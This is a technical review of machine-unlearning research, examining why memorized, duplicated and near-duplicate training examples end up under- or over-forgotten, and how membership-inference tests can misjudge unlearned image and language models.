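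Some indirect evidence links low confidence to memorization. Zhao and colleagues found a correlation of −0.80 on CIFAR-10 between a photo's memorization score and the model's confidence in it, averaged over the whole of training. That average includes the early stages, when the model hasn't yet fitted the unusual photos. Li and colleagues use the finished model's confidence, which differs much less between unusual and ordinary photos.

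The paper's second theorem, about under- and over-forgetting, describes a plausible mechanism but doesn't prove that boundary photos end above their targets and normal ones below, because it never compares a photo's final output with a retrained model's.

Li and colleagues also built a method that gives boundary and normal photos different target outputs, and tested it on a forget set of 5,000 random CIFAR-10 photos. Accuracy on the forget set fell to 82.3%, close to the retrained model's 81.2%. It stayed at 95.6% when they treated every photo as normal, and at 98.8% when they treated every photo as a boundary photo. The split clearly affected this method's results, but these accuracies are averages over the whole forget set, so we can't tell from them whether the boundary photos were the under-forgotten ones. U-LiRA had an AUC of 0.749 against the method, the lowest in their comparison but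 still well above 0.5.

### Does memorization make forgetting easier?

Chang and Khanna (2026), in *Why Some Models Resist Unlearning*, reach what looks like the opposite conclusion: "the more you memorize, the easier you forget". They analyze updates of the NegGrad+ kind, close to the original parameters. Let $w_k$ be the difference between the parameters after $k$ steps and the original ones. Each step then multiplies it by a matrix, $w_{k+1}=J_k w_k$, with

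$$J_k=I-\frac{\eta(1-\alpha)}{B}\sum_{i\in R_k}H_i+\frac{\eta\alpha}{B}\sum_{i\in F_k}H_i$$

Here $R_k$ and $F_k$ are the batches of retained and forgotten examples, $\alpha$ is the weight on forgetting, and $H_i$ describes how the loss on example $i$ curves in each direction. The retained examples pull the parameters back, and the forgotten ones push them away.

If both groups curve in the same directions, the two effects largely cancel and the model's parameters stay where they are. If the examples have little in common, random differences between batches can drive the parameters away from their original values. Chang and Khanna call the degree of alignment "coherence" and prove that $w_k$ grows without limit once the curvature passes a threshold that rises with coherence.

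Thousands of cat photos in the retain set support the model's answer on a typical cat photo, so suppressing that answer means counteracting the influence of all of them. The model's answer on a memorized example, such as a mislabelled photo, depends on details that no other photo shares, so nothing in the retain set reinforces it.

Chang and Khanna support this with a simple model in which every example contains a shared signal and its own random noise. A network trained on examples that are mostly noise has to memorize them. Coherence is the ratio of two quantities, and Chang and Khanna derive an upper bound on each. The ratio of these bounds is smaller when the signal is weak. But the ratio of two upper bounds isn't a bound on the true ratio, so this doesn't prove that memorization lowers coherence. The ratios they compare also differ by at most a factor of two.

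The analysis also assumes that every example's gradient is zero at the original parameters, as in a model that fits its training data perfectly. In the boundary argument, memorized examples have large gradients there, so the two accounts can't both describe the same model.

The experiments are more persuasive. Chang and Khanna trained CIFAR-10 classifiers on photos with different amounts of added noise, then unlearned 10% of the training set. All the models began with a loss of about 0.002 on the forget set. After 200 steps, the average loss was 0.07 with the least noise, 0.16 with a medium amount and 0.63 with the most. After 450 steps, it was 2.5, 2.9 and 5.6, but the results varied too much between runs for the gap between 2.5 and 2.9 to tell us much.

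Because the researchers chose the noise level, their experiment is causal evidence that noisier training photos make the loss rise faster. It is weaker evidence about memorization, since noise also changes what the model can learn from the other photos. The experiment also compares whole models, so it provides little evidence about whether a memorized photo is easier to forget than an ordinary one in the same model.

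More importantly, Chang and Khanna count a rising loss as successful forgetting without comparing it with a retrained model's loss. By step 450, all three average losses were above about 2.3, the loss of a classifier that gives all ten CIFAR-10 classes equal probability. Retrained models would probably do better than that on many of these photos, so the loss had probably risen too far.

Most of the disagreement with Zhao and colleagues disappears once speed is separated from distance to the target. If each step now raises the loss by 0.1 on the mislabelled cat photo and by 0.01 on the typical one, then after ten steps the mislabelled photo has a loss of 1.01, or a confidence of 36%, against a target of 5%. The typical photo has a loss of 0.11, or a confidence of 90%, against a target of 98%. The memorized, mislabelled photo is still under-forgotten even though its loss has risen ten times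 as fast, while the typical one is already over-forgotten.

Zhao and colleagues found a similar combination. After further training on the retain set, accuracy on the most memorized CIFAR-10 photos fell by 54 points, when it should have fallen by 77. Accuracy on the least memorized photos fell by less than one point, and it should have fallen by 0.3.

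## Why do repeated items survive?

Suppose the same message appears ten times in a language model's training data, and its author asks the operator to delete one of the ten records. Models trained on all ten copies complete the message correctly 90% of the time, models trained on nine copies 89% of the time, and models trained on none 1% of the time. A memorization score measures how much accuracy drops when data is left out of training. Each copy has a score of only 0.01, so it hardly seems memorized on its own, but the ten copies together have a score of 0.89.

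The target for unlearning therefore depends on what the author wants removed. If the forget set is one record, the retrained model still trains on the other nine copies, so even a perfectly unlearned model should complete the message 89% of the time. If the forget set is all ten copies, it should do so 1% of the time. If the author wants the model to forget a fact in the message, such as a phone number, the forget set also has to include every other text that gives the number, whatever its wording.

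### Texts that survive retraining

A model may still produce a text even after an operator deletes every exact copy and retrains from scratch. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, measured how often this happens. They trained language models with 350 million to 2.8 billion parameters on 33.6 billion tokens of web text. They then gave each model the first 25 tokens of every training document and kept the cases where it produced the next 25 exactly. The 1.6-billion-parameter model produced about 152,000 such sequences. They deleted these 50-token sequences wherever they occurred and trained new models on the rest. The new models still completed up to 40% of the deleted sequences word for word.

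When Liu and colleagues searched the original data for a few randomly chosen survivors, they found near-copies of every one. A stricter filter, which deleted any passage that shared at least five consecutive tokens with a target sequence, reduced the share of survivors to about 1%. Many of the remaining survivors were patterns that a model can continue without having seen them, such as counting in Roman numerals. But this filter also deletes unrelated passages that share a common phrase with a target.

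The 40% figure doesn't apply to ordinary text, because the experiment included only sequences that a model could already complete, and repeated text is more likely to be among them. The experiment does show that deleting exact matches can leave much of a memorized text in place.

A model can even learn to reproduce a passage without ever training on an intact copy. In another experiment, Liu and colleagues made many versions of a passage too recent to be in the models' training data, each with about half of the tokens replaced by random ones. After further training on these versions, even a model with 0.5 billion parameters could complete the original passage word for word.

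### How much a near-copy counts

In *Mosaic Memory*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) planted made-up sequences of 100 tokens in a language model's training data and ran a membership inference attack on them. The attack had an AUC of 0.59 when a sequence occurred once and 0.90 when it occurred ten times. The AUC was still 0.87 when the copies each differed from the original in four tokens, and 0.68 when they differed in 32.

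In a later paper, *The mosaic memory of large language models*, the same researchers (Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye, 2026) measured the AUC for a sequence planted with several near-copies, then worked out how many exact copies would give the same AUC. Across four models, a near-copy with 10% of its tokens changed was equivalent to at least 0.6 of an exact copy, and a near-copy with half of its tokens changed was equivalent to 0.13 to 0.19 of one. Shared wording mattered much more than shared meaning. Near-copies whose replacement tokens fitted the sense increased memorization only slightly more than those with random replacements.

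Near-copies are also common. Shilov and colleagues searched SlimPajama, a training dataset whose makers had already removed duplicate documents. A sequence with 1,000 exact copies had on average another 3,000 near-copies within ten edits, or about 10% of its tokens. If each near-copy has 0.6 times the effect of an exact copy, the 3,000 near-copies have the effect of 1,800 exact ones. Deleting all 1,000 exact copies would then leave 64% of the combined effect (1,800 of 2,800). This estimate is rough because each copy probably has less effect once a model has trained on thousands of them.

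### Copies in the shadow models' data

Copies can also spoil the tests described earlier. If LiRA's shadow models each train on a random half of the data and the message occurs ten times, a model that lacks one particular copy has only a 1 in 512 chance of also lacking the other nine. With 256 shadow models, about 128 lack the copy under test, and the expected number trained without any copy is 0.25. The group without the tested copy therefore consists almost entirely of models trained on the same message. It looks like the group with the tested copy, so the attack finds nothing. This result is correct for the single copy, but a tester could easily take it to mean that the message is safe.

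One near-copy is enough to make the test miss under-forgetting. Suppose a photo's logit follows $N(0,1)$ in models trained on neither the photo nor its near-copy, and $N(4,1)$ in models trained on only the near-copy. Half of the models in the "never seen" group will have trained on the near-copy, so a Gaussian fitted to the whole group has a mean of 2 and a variance of 5. Suppose an operator then tries to remove both versions, and the unlearned model's logit is 3. Only about 0.13% of models trained on neither version would have a logit that high, but under the fitted Gaussian the figure is 33%, so the test would pass the photo even though it is badly under-forgotten.

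A tester could spot this problem by plotting the logits, which would show two peaks. To fix it, the tester can either include all versions of an item in a shadow model's data or leave them all out. This fits a suggestion by Liu and colleagues that the unit of membership could be a group of similar sequences, but the tester has to find the near-copies first.

### When the operator looks for copies

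*Data Duplication* (Ye, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) studied how well an operator can remove data from a model when someone is working against them. In its scenario, a person adds copies of other people's photos to the training data, asks for the added photos to be removed, and then accuses the operator of failing to remove them.

Even a retrained model failed the check. On CIFAR-10, a model retrained without the 600 requested photos, but with their counterparts still in the data, was 72.2% accurate on the removed photos and 67.8% accurate on new ones. For a larger network trained on photos of house numbers, the figures were 100% and 94.4%. Ye and colleagues call this a failure of the gold standard, but the retrained model is correct by definition if the request covers only the added photos. It failed because the check required it to perform the same on the removed photos as on new ones, which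 is the target for removing every copy.

Ye and colleagues then let the operator search for copies and remove them too. The search compared the photos' features, computed by a separate image classifier, and found about half of the near-copies, which they had designed to escape detection. They also tested an ideal operator who found all the near-copies. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10. Fisher forgetting adds random noise to the model's parameters, and relabelling trains the model on wrong labels for the forget set.

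| Method | Half of the copies found: removed photos | Half of the copies found: new photos | All copies found: removed photos | All copies found: new photos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 84.1% | 69.1% | 84.1% | 69.1% |
| Retraining | 75.9% | 68.8% | 69.5% | 67.7% |
| Fisher forgetting | 83.9% | 69.0% | 83.9% | 69.0% |
| Relabelling | 13.8% | 13.2% | 12.5% | 11.4% |
| Relabelling, then further training | 75.6% | 65.6% | 75.6% | 65.6% |

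The retrained model was 7.1 points more accurate on the removed photos than on new ones when half of the copies were still in the data. After all the copies were removed, the gap was 1.8 points, which could easily be chance with a few hundred photos.

Giving the approximate methods a complete list of copies made almost no difference. Fisher forgetting barely changed accuracy on the removed photos, and relabelling ruined the model. So undetected copies were not the main reason these methods failed. The detection rate of one half may also be too low for accidental copies, since nobody designs those to go unnoticed.

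### Biographies repeated ten times

Facts are harder to find than copies because people state them in many ways. *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally* (Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach, 2025) tests whether a language model forgets a fact less easily if the fact appears more often in its training data.

Krishnan and colleagues generated 10,000 biographies of invented people, each giving a birthday, birth city, university, major, employer and place of work, along with 60,000 questions and answers about them. A sixth of the people formed a high-count group, and another sixth formed a low-count group. The high-count biographies appeared ten times as often as the others, and each repetition gave the same facts in newly chosen sentences. The researchers trained GPT-2 models with 20 million to 210 million parameters on all the biographies, but only on the questions about a separate half of the people.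 The models still learned to answer about 80% of the questions about the others.

They unlearned one type of fact at a time, using only questions and answers about those facts and about people the model should remember. They then tested the model by asking it the questions and by giving it the start of a biography to complete. They scored both tests with ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap.

After the smallest model unlearned people's employers, its question-answering score was below 20% for both groups, but its completion score was about 20 points higher for the high-count group. A tester who only asked questions would have missed this difference. The larger models also retained more of the high-count group, as did models trained with SimNPO, a variant of NPO that doesn't compare the model with its original version. Training the model to answer "I don't know" was the exception, but only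 because it removed almost nothing, leaving completion scores at 98% or more for both groups.

The gap between the two tests grew in larger models. Gradient ascent suppressed answers to questions more effectively, but more of the biographies survived. Although 210 million parameters is very small for a language model, these results suggest that tests based only on questions could become more misleading as models grow.

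The experiment makes sense only as a test of removing facts, because the questions in the forget set were never in the training data. Retraining without those records would produce the original model, so there would be nothing to unlearn. Krishnan and colleagues trained no model without the biographies, but the target is fairly clear because they assigned the facts at random. A model that had never seen a person's biography could only guess the employer, however often that biography would have appeared. The target was therefore the same for both groups, and the high-count group ended further above it.

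Both groups started with completion scores of around 99%, so the distance to the target doesn't obviously explain the difference. The models may have been more confident about the high-count group, which the scores would not show. Krishnan and colleagues suggest that repetition strengthens a model's "belief" in a fact. But variety may matter more than repetition. The models saw each high-count fact in several different sentences and each low-count fact in fewer, and the completion test used new wording. A fact learned in several forms may survive damage better when the test presents it in another form. Repeating some biographies ten times word for word would help distinguish the two explanations.

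### Common and rare facts in OLMo

Krishnan and colleagues also tested real facts in OLMo-7B, a language model whose training data is public. They used country capitals, book authors and a mixed set of questions drawn from Wikipedia. For each fact, they counted how often the two names, such as "China" and "Beijing", occurred within 200 tokens of each other in the training data, and sorted the facts into low-, medium- and high-count groups. The median count in the high-count group was about 170 to 820 times that in the low-count group, depending on the type of fact.

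They unlearned 100 facts from either the low- or the high-count group while training on medium-count facts to limit the damage. They then tested the model with reworded questions and, separately, had it judge whether each question-and-answer pair was true. For a similar loss of general usefulness, the model forgot fewer of the high-count facts. Even where it stopped answering questions about these facts, its true-or-false score stayed at 99% or more of its original value.

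This is weaker evidence about repetition than the biographies provide, because common facts differ from rare ones in more than how often they are repeated. One high-count question is which continent Canada is in, and a model could infer the answer from many other facts. One low-count question is who published *Pac-Man Pinball Advance*. There is also no practical way to train the reference model, because "China" and "Beijing" occur close together about 28 million times in the training data, and an operator would have to decide which of those passages to delete.

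### Repetition in a translation model

An earlier study seems to point the other way. Baluta, Lamblin and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning in- vs. out-of-distribution data in LLMs under gradient-based methods*, trained a model with 220 million parameters to translate between English and German. They added sets of 512 ordinary sentence pairs that the model saw 1, 10 or 100 times during training, and similar sets of random ten-character strings. They then ran 16 steps of gradient ascent on one set at a time.

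Their score compares an item with reference strings $r_1,\dots,r_n$ that were never in the training data. With $\ell(x)$ for a model's loss on item $x$,

$$g(x)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\frac{\ell(x)}{\ell(x)+\ell(r_j)}$$

This is about 1/2 if the item is as surprising to the model as the reference strings are, and lower if it is more familiar. The "generalized exposure" of the item is

$$\mathrm{GenEx}(x)=\log_2\frac{\text{average } g(x) \text{ over retrained models}}{\text{average } g(x) \text{ over unlearned models}}$$

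Suppose $g$ is 0.5 for retrained models. If it is 0.25 for unlearned models, exposure is 1 and the item is under-forgotten. If it is 0.6 for unlearned models, exposure is about −0.26 and the item is over-forgotten.

Items repeated more often had higher exposure before unlearning. During unlearning, the exposure of ordinary sentences fell quickly, sometimes below zero, and translation quality fell with it. Random strings, by contrast, still had an average exposure above 1 after all 16 steps, but translation quality hardly suffered.

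Baluta and colleagues also sorted the ordinary sentences by difficulty, measured by the loss of a model that never trained on them. Difficult sentences with many repetitions had a slightly better trade-off between forgetting and translation quality, because gradient ascent didn't push them as far past their target. The evidence for this is modest, since it comes from two models trained with different repetition counts for the same sentences, and they state elsewhere that unlearning more memorized or more difficult examples does more damage to the model.

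They found too that difficulty and memorization were only weakly correlated for sentences the model had seen once, but strongly correlated for those it had seen 100 times. Much of this follows from the definitions. They define memorization as the log-probability of a sentence in the original model minus its log-probability in a model that never saw it. Apart from small differences in how they average over models, this means

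$$\text{memorization}=\text{difficulty}-\text{loss of the original model}$$

Suppose two sentences have difficulties of 20 and 60. If the original model has seen them 100 times, its loss on both may be close to 0, so their memorization is also about 20 and 60. If it has seen them once, its losses might be 18 and 57, which gives memorization of 2 and 3. Repetition strengthens the correlation between difficulty and memorization because it brings the original model's loss close to 0, and this happens regardless of what unlearning does afterwards.

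### Too little or too much

The two studies are compatible. Repeated items start further from their target loss, so repetition looks like an obstacle after a little unlearning but an advantage after a lot. Suppose two sentences both have a loss of 3.0 in models that never saw them, which makes 3.0 the target. In the original model, the sentence seen once has a loss of 2.5, and the sentence seen 100 times has a loss of 0.1. If gradient ascent raises both losses by 0.5, the sentence seen once reaches the target, but the repeated one is still badly under-forgotten at 0.6. If the ascent continues until both losses have risen by 3.0, the repeated sentence ends close to the target at 3.1, while the other overshoots it at 5.5.

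The studies also tested for different things. Baluta and colleagues measured the loss on the same sentences they had unlearned. Krishnan and colleagues unlearned questions and then looked for the same facts in biographies. The repeated facts survived there, even though the model had lost the answers to the questions. More gradient ascent on the questions might not have removed these facts, because the unlearning data didn't include biographies.

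All of this assumes that every copy should be removed. If someone asks for only one of the 100 copies to be removed, the correct loss on that sentence is still about 0.1, and any noticeable rise is over-forgetting. Gradient ascent can't target one copy, because the copies are identical and a step that raises the loss on one raises it on all of them. Baluta and colleagues saw a similar effect among sentences that were similar but not identical. Unlearning one set also lowered the exposure of its closest neighbours in the training data.

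## Why are some examples forgotten too much?

Gradient ascent has no natural stopping point, and an operator who hasn't retrained the model doesn't know where to stop for any given example. Georgiev and colleagues describe this as the missing-targets problem.

The problem doesn't arise for simple models with a single best set of parameters, since further training on the retain set leads to the retrained model from any starting point. But a large neural network that has already fitted its training data often changes too little on the forget set when trained further on only the retain set. Most methods therefore directly increase the loss on the forget set.

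### A push that speeds up

Gradient ascent also moves fastest when it is close to the target of a heavily memorized example. The change it makes to a label's logit at each step is proportional to $1-p$, where $p$ is the model's confidence in that label, so the steps get larger as confidence falls. Suppose a photo starts at 99% confidence and each step lowers its logit by $1-p$. It takes about 50 steps to reach 98%, the target for the typical cat in the earlier examples, and about 105 steps in total to reach 50%. Four more steps bring it to 5%, the target for the cat labelled "chair", and another four bring it to 0.1%.

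Georgiev and colleagues measured overshooting during unlearning with SCRUB on CIFAR-10. For each photo, they fitted a Gaussian to the outputs of retrained models, then tracked how likely the unlearned models' average output was under it. For many forgotten photos, the output came close to its target and then moved past it, at a time that varied between photos. Overshooting became rare when they instead trained the model towards the retrained models' actual outputs, which suggests that the lack of targets had caused it.

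Later work found the same sensitivity to stopping time. Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues (2025), in *Ascent Fails to Forget*, ran gradient ascent with many settings, and most runs either barely changed the model or ruined it. Some runs unlearned a set of ten random photos, but only with the right learning rate and stopping time. Picking these after seeing the final scores can make the method look more reliable than it is. *Statistical Roughness-Informed Machine Unlearning* (2026) switched off early stopping and ran several methods for 120 steps each. One of them, AGU, reached its target and then clearly overshot it, while accuracy on the retain set declined.

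*Provable Unlearning with Gradient Ascent on Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) proves that a single step of gradient ascent, if carefully sized, is enough for unlearning in linear models and a simple kind of neural network. It is difficult to find the right size for a large network and for many examples at once.

### When the right change is no change

For some examples, any push is too much. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues analyze a small classifier whose simplest case has one weight, $w$, and training examples that all have the same loss, $e^{-w}$. With a penalty $\lambda$ on large weights, training minimizes

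$$e^{-w}+\frac{\lambda}{2}w^2$$

Retraining on half of the examples minimizes the same expression, so forgetting the other half should leave $w$ unchanged. If the operator instead combines descent on the retained half with ascent on the forgotten half, the two losses cancel:

$$e^{-w}-e^{-w}+\frac{\lambda}{2}w^2=\frac{\lambda}{2}w^2$$

The minimum is now at $w=0$, where the model has learned nothing. Every step moves the model further from the retrained model, so stopping early only limits how far it goes. The typical cat photo is close to this case, because thousands of retained photos support the same answer.

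For a large random forget set, an operator can at least estimate the average target. A retrained model has seen neither the forgotten photos nor the test photos, so it should be about equally accurate on both. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues bound the probability that the two accuracies differ by $\epsilon$ or more at $2e^{-2n\epsilon^2}$, where $n$ is the number of forgotten photos. For 1,000 photos and a difference of five percentage points, the bound is about 1.3%. For one photo and a difference of 50 points, the bound exceeds 100%, so it provides no target for a single removal.

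### How a high loss gives an example away

An unusually high loss can reveal that an example was in the training data and that somebody wanted it removed. *MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for language models, gives the example of a patient whose record was used to train a diagnostic model. Anyone who learns that the record was in the data can associate the patient with the disease, even if the operator has since tried to remove the record.

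Lee and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 7 billion parameters on BBC news articles and then tried to remove some of them. They measured the result with PrivLeak, here the percentage difference in AUC between the unlearned and retrained models. The AUC is the chance that a forgotten article looks less familiar to the model than an unseen one. The retrained model's AUC was 0.47, close to the 0.5 of random guessing.

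| Model | PrivLeak | Approximate AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Original | −99.8% | 0.00 |
| Retrained | 0% | 0.47 |
| Gradient ascent, with training on the retain set | 108.1% | 0.98 |
| NPO, with training on the retain set | 105.8% | 0.97 |
| Gradient ascent, kept close to the original on the retain set | −96.1% | 0.02 |
| NPO, kept close to the original on the retain set | −95.8% | 0.02 |

An AUC of 0.98 reveals as much as one of 0.02, since the attacker only has to reverse the guess. When Lee and colleagues combined either method with training on the retain set, the articles went from far too familiar to far too unfamiliar. When they instead penalized changes to the model's outputs on the retain set, the articles stayed almost as exposed as in the original model. The stopping rule probably contributed, because it didn't depend on the loss on the forget set. They stopped when the model's usefulness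 on the retain set fell below the retrained model's, or else after ten epochs (passes through the data).

The retrained model scored 20.8 for reproducing the articles' original text, while the two over-forgetting models scored 4.9 and 1.2. A reader who saw only these scores and assumed that lower is better would conclude that the two models had forgotten the articles especially well, and would miss that they had forgotten too much.

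Extreme overshooting may be detectable without shadow models. A language model that guesses evenly among 50,000 tokens has a loss of $\log 50{,}000$, or about 10.8 per token, so an average loss of 15 on an ordinary English sentence would look suspicious.

### Random strings and personal facts in PaLM 2

The rise and fall of exposure is easiest to see in a 2024 experiment by Hayes and colleagues on PaLM 2, a language model from Google. They fine-tuned it on LIMA, a set of 1,000 prompts with high-quality responses, to which they had added 300 examples of their own:

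- 100 random strings of letters and digits
- 100 requests for private information with invented answers, such as Jane Doe's salary
- 100 questions with false or adversarial answers, such as that the moon consists of cheddar cheese and cardboard

Hayes and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning 20 times with the data in different orders. After 15 epochs, the models completed all 300 prompts with the responses they had been trained on. The researchers also fine-tuned 20 models on LIMA alone. They then unlearned one group of 100 examples at a time from the models trained on the extra examples, using ten epochs of either gradient ascent or further training on the retain set. For each combination of group and method, ten unlearned models and ten LIMA-only models served as shadow models for U-LiRA, and the rest were its targets.

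U-LiRA's accuracy on the personal facts and false answers declined slowly but never fell below 80%. On the random strings, the attack was weakest after two epochs, when the strings' losses in unlearned models overlapped heavily with those in models that had never seen them. From the third epoch, the two groups of losses separated again, with their order reversed, and by the tenth the attack was as accurate as before unlearning. Stopping after two epochs would therefore have left the personal facts badly exposed, but continuing in order to remove them would have exposed the strings again.

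It isn't entirely clear which method produced this pattern. Hayes and colleagues attribute it to GradDesc, their name for further training on the retain set. That would be surprising, because that method doesn't deliberately raise the loss on the strings. But in a related experiment, a caption has GradDesc where the text has gradient ascent, so the label may be a mistake here too.

The 80% is also hard to interpret because the comparison models had trained on none of the 300 extra examples. A model correctly retrained without the personal facts would still have trained on the strings and the false answers. U-LiRA may have detected some of that difference, so its accuracy might have stayed above 50% even after correct retraining. That difference can't explain why the strings became exposed again, since the comparison models stayed the same throughout.

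Random strings aren't always forgotten too much, either. In the translation model that Baluta and colleagues tested, they still hadn't been forgotten enough after 16 steps of gradient ascent. In PaLM 2, Hayes and colleagues tried to stop unlearning each string when it reached its own target, but the probabilities of many strings kept falling. They suspect that the model was learning to assign a high loss to any random string.

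Overshooting makes it harder to extract a secret by asking the model for it. But someone who can read the model's probabilities could compare many possible salaries for Jane Doe. If one has a far lower probability than its neighbours, it may be the one the operator tried to remove.

### Photos that unlearning exposes

Hayes and colleagues also checked whether unlearning had made individual CIFAR-10 photos safer. For each of the 5,000 photos in one class, they averaged the change in U-LiRA's membership probability, from before unlearning to after, across 100 models that had unlearned that photo. SCRUB and l1-sparse reduced exposure for most photos, while retraining only the last layers of the network had little effect. But every method left some photos more exposed than before.

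Over-forgetting probably explains why some photos became more exposed. Unlearning can do little to hide a photo that the model barely memorized, and it can make the photo stand out by lowering the model's confidence on it. This is an inference, because Hayes and colleagues didn't report whether the more exposed photos ended above or below their targets.

The outcome for a photo can also change from run to run. For one photo, Hayes and colleagues built 100 models with SCRUB that differed only in the order of the data. U-LiRA correctly classified the photo as unlearned in 90 of them and misclassified it as unseen in the other ten. A stopping point that works for a photo in one run may therefore be wrong for the same photo in another.

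### Forget sets dominated by a few classes

Most experiments draw the forget set at random, so every class loses a similar share of its photos. But a real person's data may be concentrated in a few categories, a case that Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied in *FaLW*. They say a photo has an "unlearning deviation" if the unlearned model's confidence in the photo's label differs from the retrained model's by more than a small tolerance, in either direction.

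Yu and colleagues state as a proposition that methods with access only to the forget set are prone to severe over-forgetting. Their proof uses the example of relabelling, which trains the model on a wrong label for the photo. This training pushes down the model's confidence $p$ in the correct label, with a force proportional to $p$. The push weakens as $p$ falls but never reverses, so $p$ keeps falling towards zero, even though a retrained model would often still recognize the photo.

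This is what happens if the process is never stopped, but an operator may stop it much earlier. Gradient ascent uses only the forget set. In nine of the ten settings that Yu and colleagues report, it forgot too little on average, leaving accuracy on that set 28 to 55 points above the retrained model's.

The experiment creates imbalance by making the number of forgotten photos in the $k$-th largest class proportional to $k^{-\gamma}$. When $\gamma=0$, every class loses the same number of photos, and a larger $\gamma$ concentrates the removals in fewer classes. The table shows accuracy on the forget set after removing 30% of CIFAR-100 with SalUn, a relabelling method that also trains on the retain set.

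| Imbalance, $\gamma$ | Retrained | SalUn | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59.1% | 56.9% | −2.2 |
| 1/2 | 50.4% | 48.5% | −1.9 |
| 1 | 19.3% | 21.8% | +2.5 |
| 3/2 | 4.4% | 5.8% | +1.3 |
| 2 | 1.8% | 4.8% | +3.0 |

As imbalance grows, SalUn goes from forgetting slightly too much on average to forgetting slightly too little. Yet Yu and colleagues conclude that SalUn over-forgets "tail" classes, which have few photos in the forget set, and that this gets worse with imbalance. In one sentence, however, they write that under-forgetting of these classes increases.

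Their figures support over-forgetting. They report exact differences by class only for a version of their own method, FaLW. At $\gamma=3/2$, its accuracy was 0.5 points above the retrained model's on "head" classes, which have the most forgotten photos, but 10 points below on middle classes and 12 points below on tail classes. The overall difference was only +0.2 points. These numbers are consistent only if about 97% of the forgotten photos are in head classes, so the average barely reflects the tail classes.

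The targets, meaning a retrained model's accuracy on the forgotten photos, explain much of the pattern. CIFAR-100 has only 500 training photos per class, so a very uneven forget set must include nearly all the photos in its largest classes. A model retrained without them gets almost every one wrong, so unlearning can hardly push accuracy below the target. Tail classes keep most of their photos, so retrained models still recognize many of the forgotten ones, and unlearning can lower accuracy much further.

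FaLW tries to correct this by changing how hard an existing method pushes on each photo. It multiplies the photo's forgetting loss by

$$w=1+\mathrm{sign}(z)\,\tanh(|z|)^{1/B},\qquad z=\frac{p-\mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $p$ is the model's current confidence in the photo's label, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of its confidence on unseen photos of the same class. With $B=1$, the weight is 1.96 for a photo two standard deviations above the mean and 0.04 for a photo two below. $B$ is larger for classes with few forgotten photos, so their weights change more sharply with confidence. At $\gamma=2$, this correction for class size reduced over-forgetting in tail classes from 19 points to 13.

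FaLW brought average accuracy on the forget set to within 1.2 points of the retrained model's at every level of imbalance. It was less effective against severe under-forgetting because it can at most double the push toward forgetting. In one test with gradient ascent, accuracy fell from 95% to only 90%, while the target was 62%.

FaLW also replaces each photo's missing target with an average for its class, which can be badly wrong for a memorized photo. Suppose the model's confidence on unseen chairs has a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.2. Once its confidence that the mislabelled cat is a chair has fallen to 0.4, FaLW treats the photo as over-forgotten and almost stops lowering that confidence, although a retrained model would give only 0.05.

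## What happens to the examples that should stay?

A model retrained without the removed examples still trains on the retained ones, so a correctly unlearned model should behave on each retained example as the retrained model would. An unlearning method can fail at this by making the model lose what it learned from a retained example, or by making that example easier to detect as training data.

### Retained photos that the model forgets

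In 2025, Naderloui and colleagues checked how well unlearned models classified the vulnerable photos that stayed in the training data. On CIFAR-10, a retrained model got 96.19% of them right. Models unlearned with four approximate methods averaged about 65%, although their accuracy on the whole retain set was still between 94% and 98%.

| Model | CIFAR-10, all retained photos | CIFAR-10, vulnerable retained photos | CIFAR-100, all retained photos | CIFAR-100, vulnerable retained photos |
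|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 99.8% | 96.2% | 99.9% | 99% |
| l1-sparse | 94.8% | 45.1% | 87.5% | 50.5% |
| SCRUB | 97.6% | 70.1% | 96% | 83.7% |
| GA+ | 94.4% | 62.5% | 99.1% | 100% |
| NegGrad+ | 96.9% | 81.0% | 91.9% | 87.0% |

On CIFAR-100, the average over the four methods was 80.3%, but GA+ did no damage to these photos. L1-sparse was the worst method on both datasets. It had also leaked the least about its forgotten photos, so an operator who chose a method by leakage alone would have picked it. Naderloui and colleagues suspect that l1-sparse did badly because it set about 60% of the parameters to zero. But when they reduced this share to 7%, accuracy on the vulnerable photos changed by only 1–2%. If they measured that change from the 45.1%, sparsity can't be the main cause.

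A more general explanation is that no other retained photos support the model's answer on such a photo, so a small change in the parameters can destroy the details that answer depends on. The original model learned those details over 50 passes through the data, whereas GA+ had at most five passes to restore them.

Vulnerable photos were about 2.5% of the CIFAR-10 training data, so a 31-point drop in accuracy on them would lower overall accuracy by only about 0.8 points. Overall accuracy fell by 2 to 5 points, so the methods also reduced accuracy on many other photos. The exact figures for the vulnerable photos are less certain, because about 100 of them stayed in training in the main experiments. With 100 photos, an accuracy of 65% has a standard error of about 5 points, which is small compared with the gap to 96% but large enough that SCRUB's lead over GA+ could be chance.

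Some of these losses don't harm the model's users. If the cat labelled "chair" stays in the training data and the model stops calling it a chair, the model has arguably improved, even though it now matches the retraining standard less closely. But many memorized photos are unusual and correctly labelled, and Feldman argued in 2019 that a model may need to memorize such examples to do well on rare cases.

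Unlearning can also change a network internally while accuracy on the retain set stays good. In *Erased, but Not Gone*, Yong, Ong and Chan (2026) removed a whole class from CIFAR-10 classifiers. Accuracy on the retained photos was 99.0% after SCRUB and 98.7% after retraining. They also measured the average direction in which the photos' internal representations had moved from the original model, on a scale where 1 means the same direction as retraining and −1 the opposite. SCRUB scored −0.28, while a separate retrained model agreed only moderately with the first, scoring 0.54. Because the score is an average over all retained photos, it doesn't show which ones were most affected.

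### Retained photos that become easier to detect

In 2024, Hayes and colleagues ran the U-LiRA attack on the retained photos of one CIFAR-10 class, before and after unlearning. The attack did better on nearly 70% of them after NegGrad+, and on more than half after SCRUB and l1-sparse. They think overfitting is the likely cause, because these methods train further on the retain set. They suggest using differential privacy during this further training.

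The 70% counts every photo whose membership probability rose, however slightly. If unlearning had shifted the probabilities at random, about half would have risen, so the results for SCRUB and l1-sparse are weaker evidence than they seem. Hayes and colleagues compared the unlearned models with the original models rather than retrained ones, so retraining might have produced some of the same increase.

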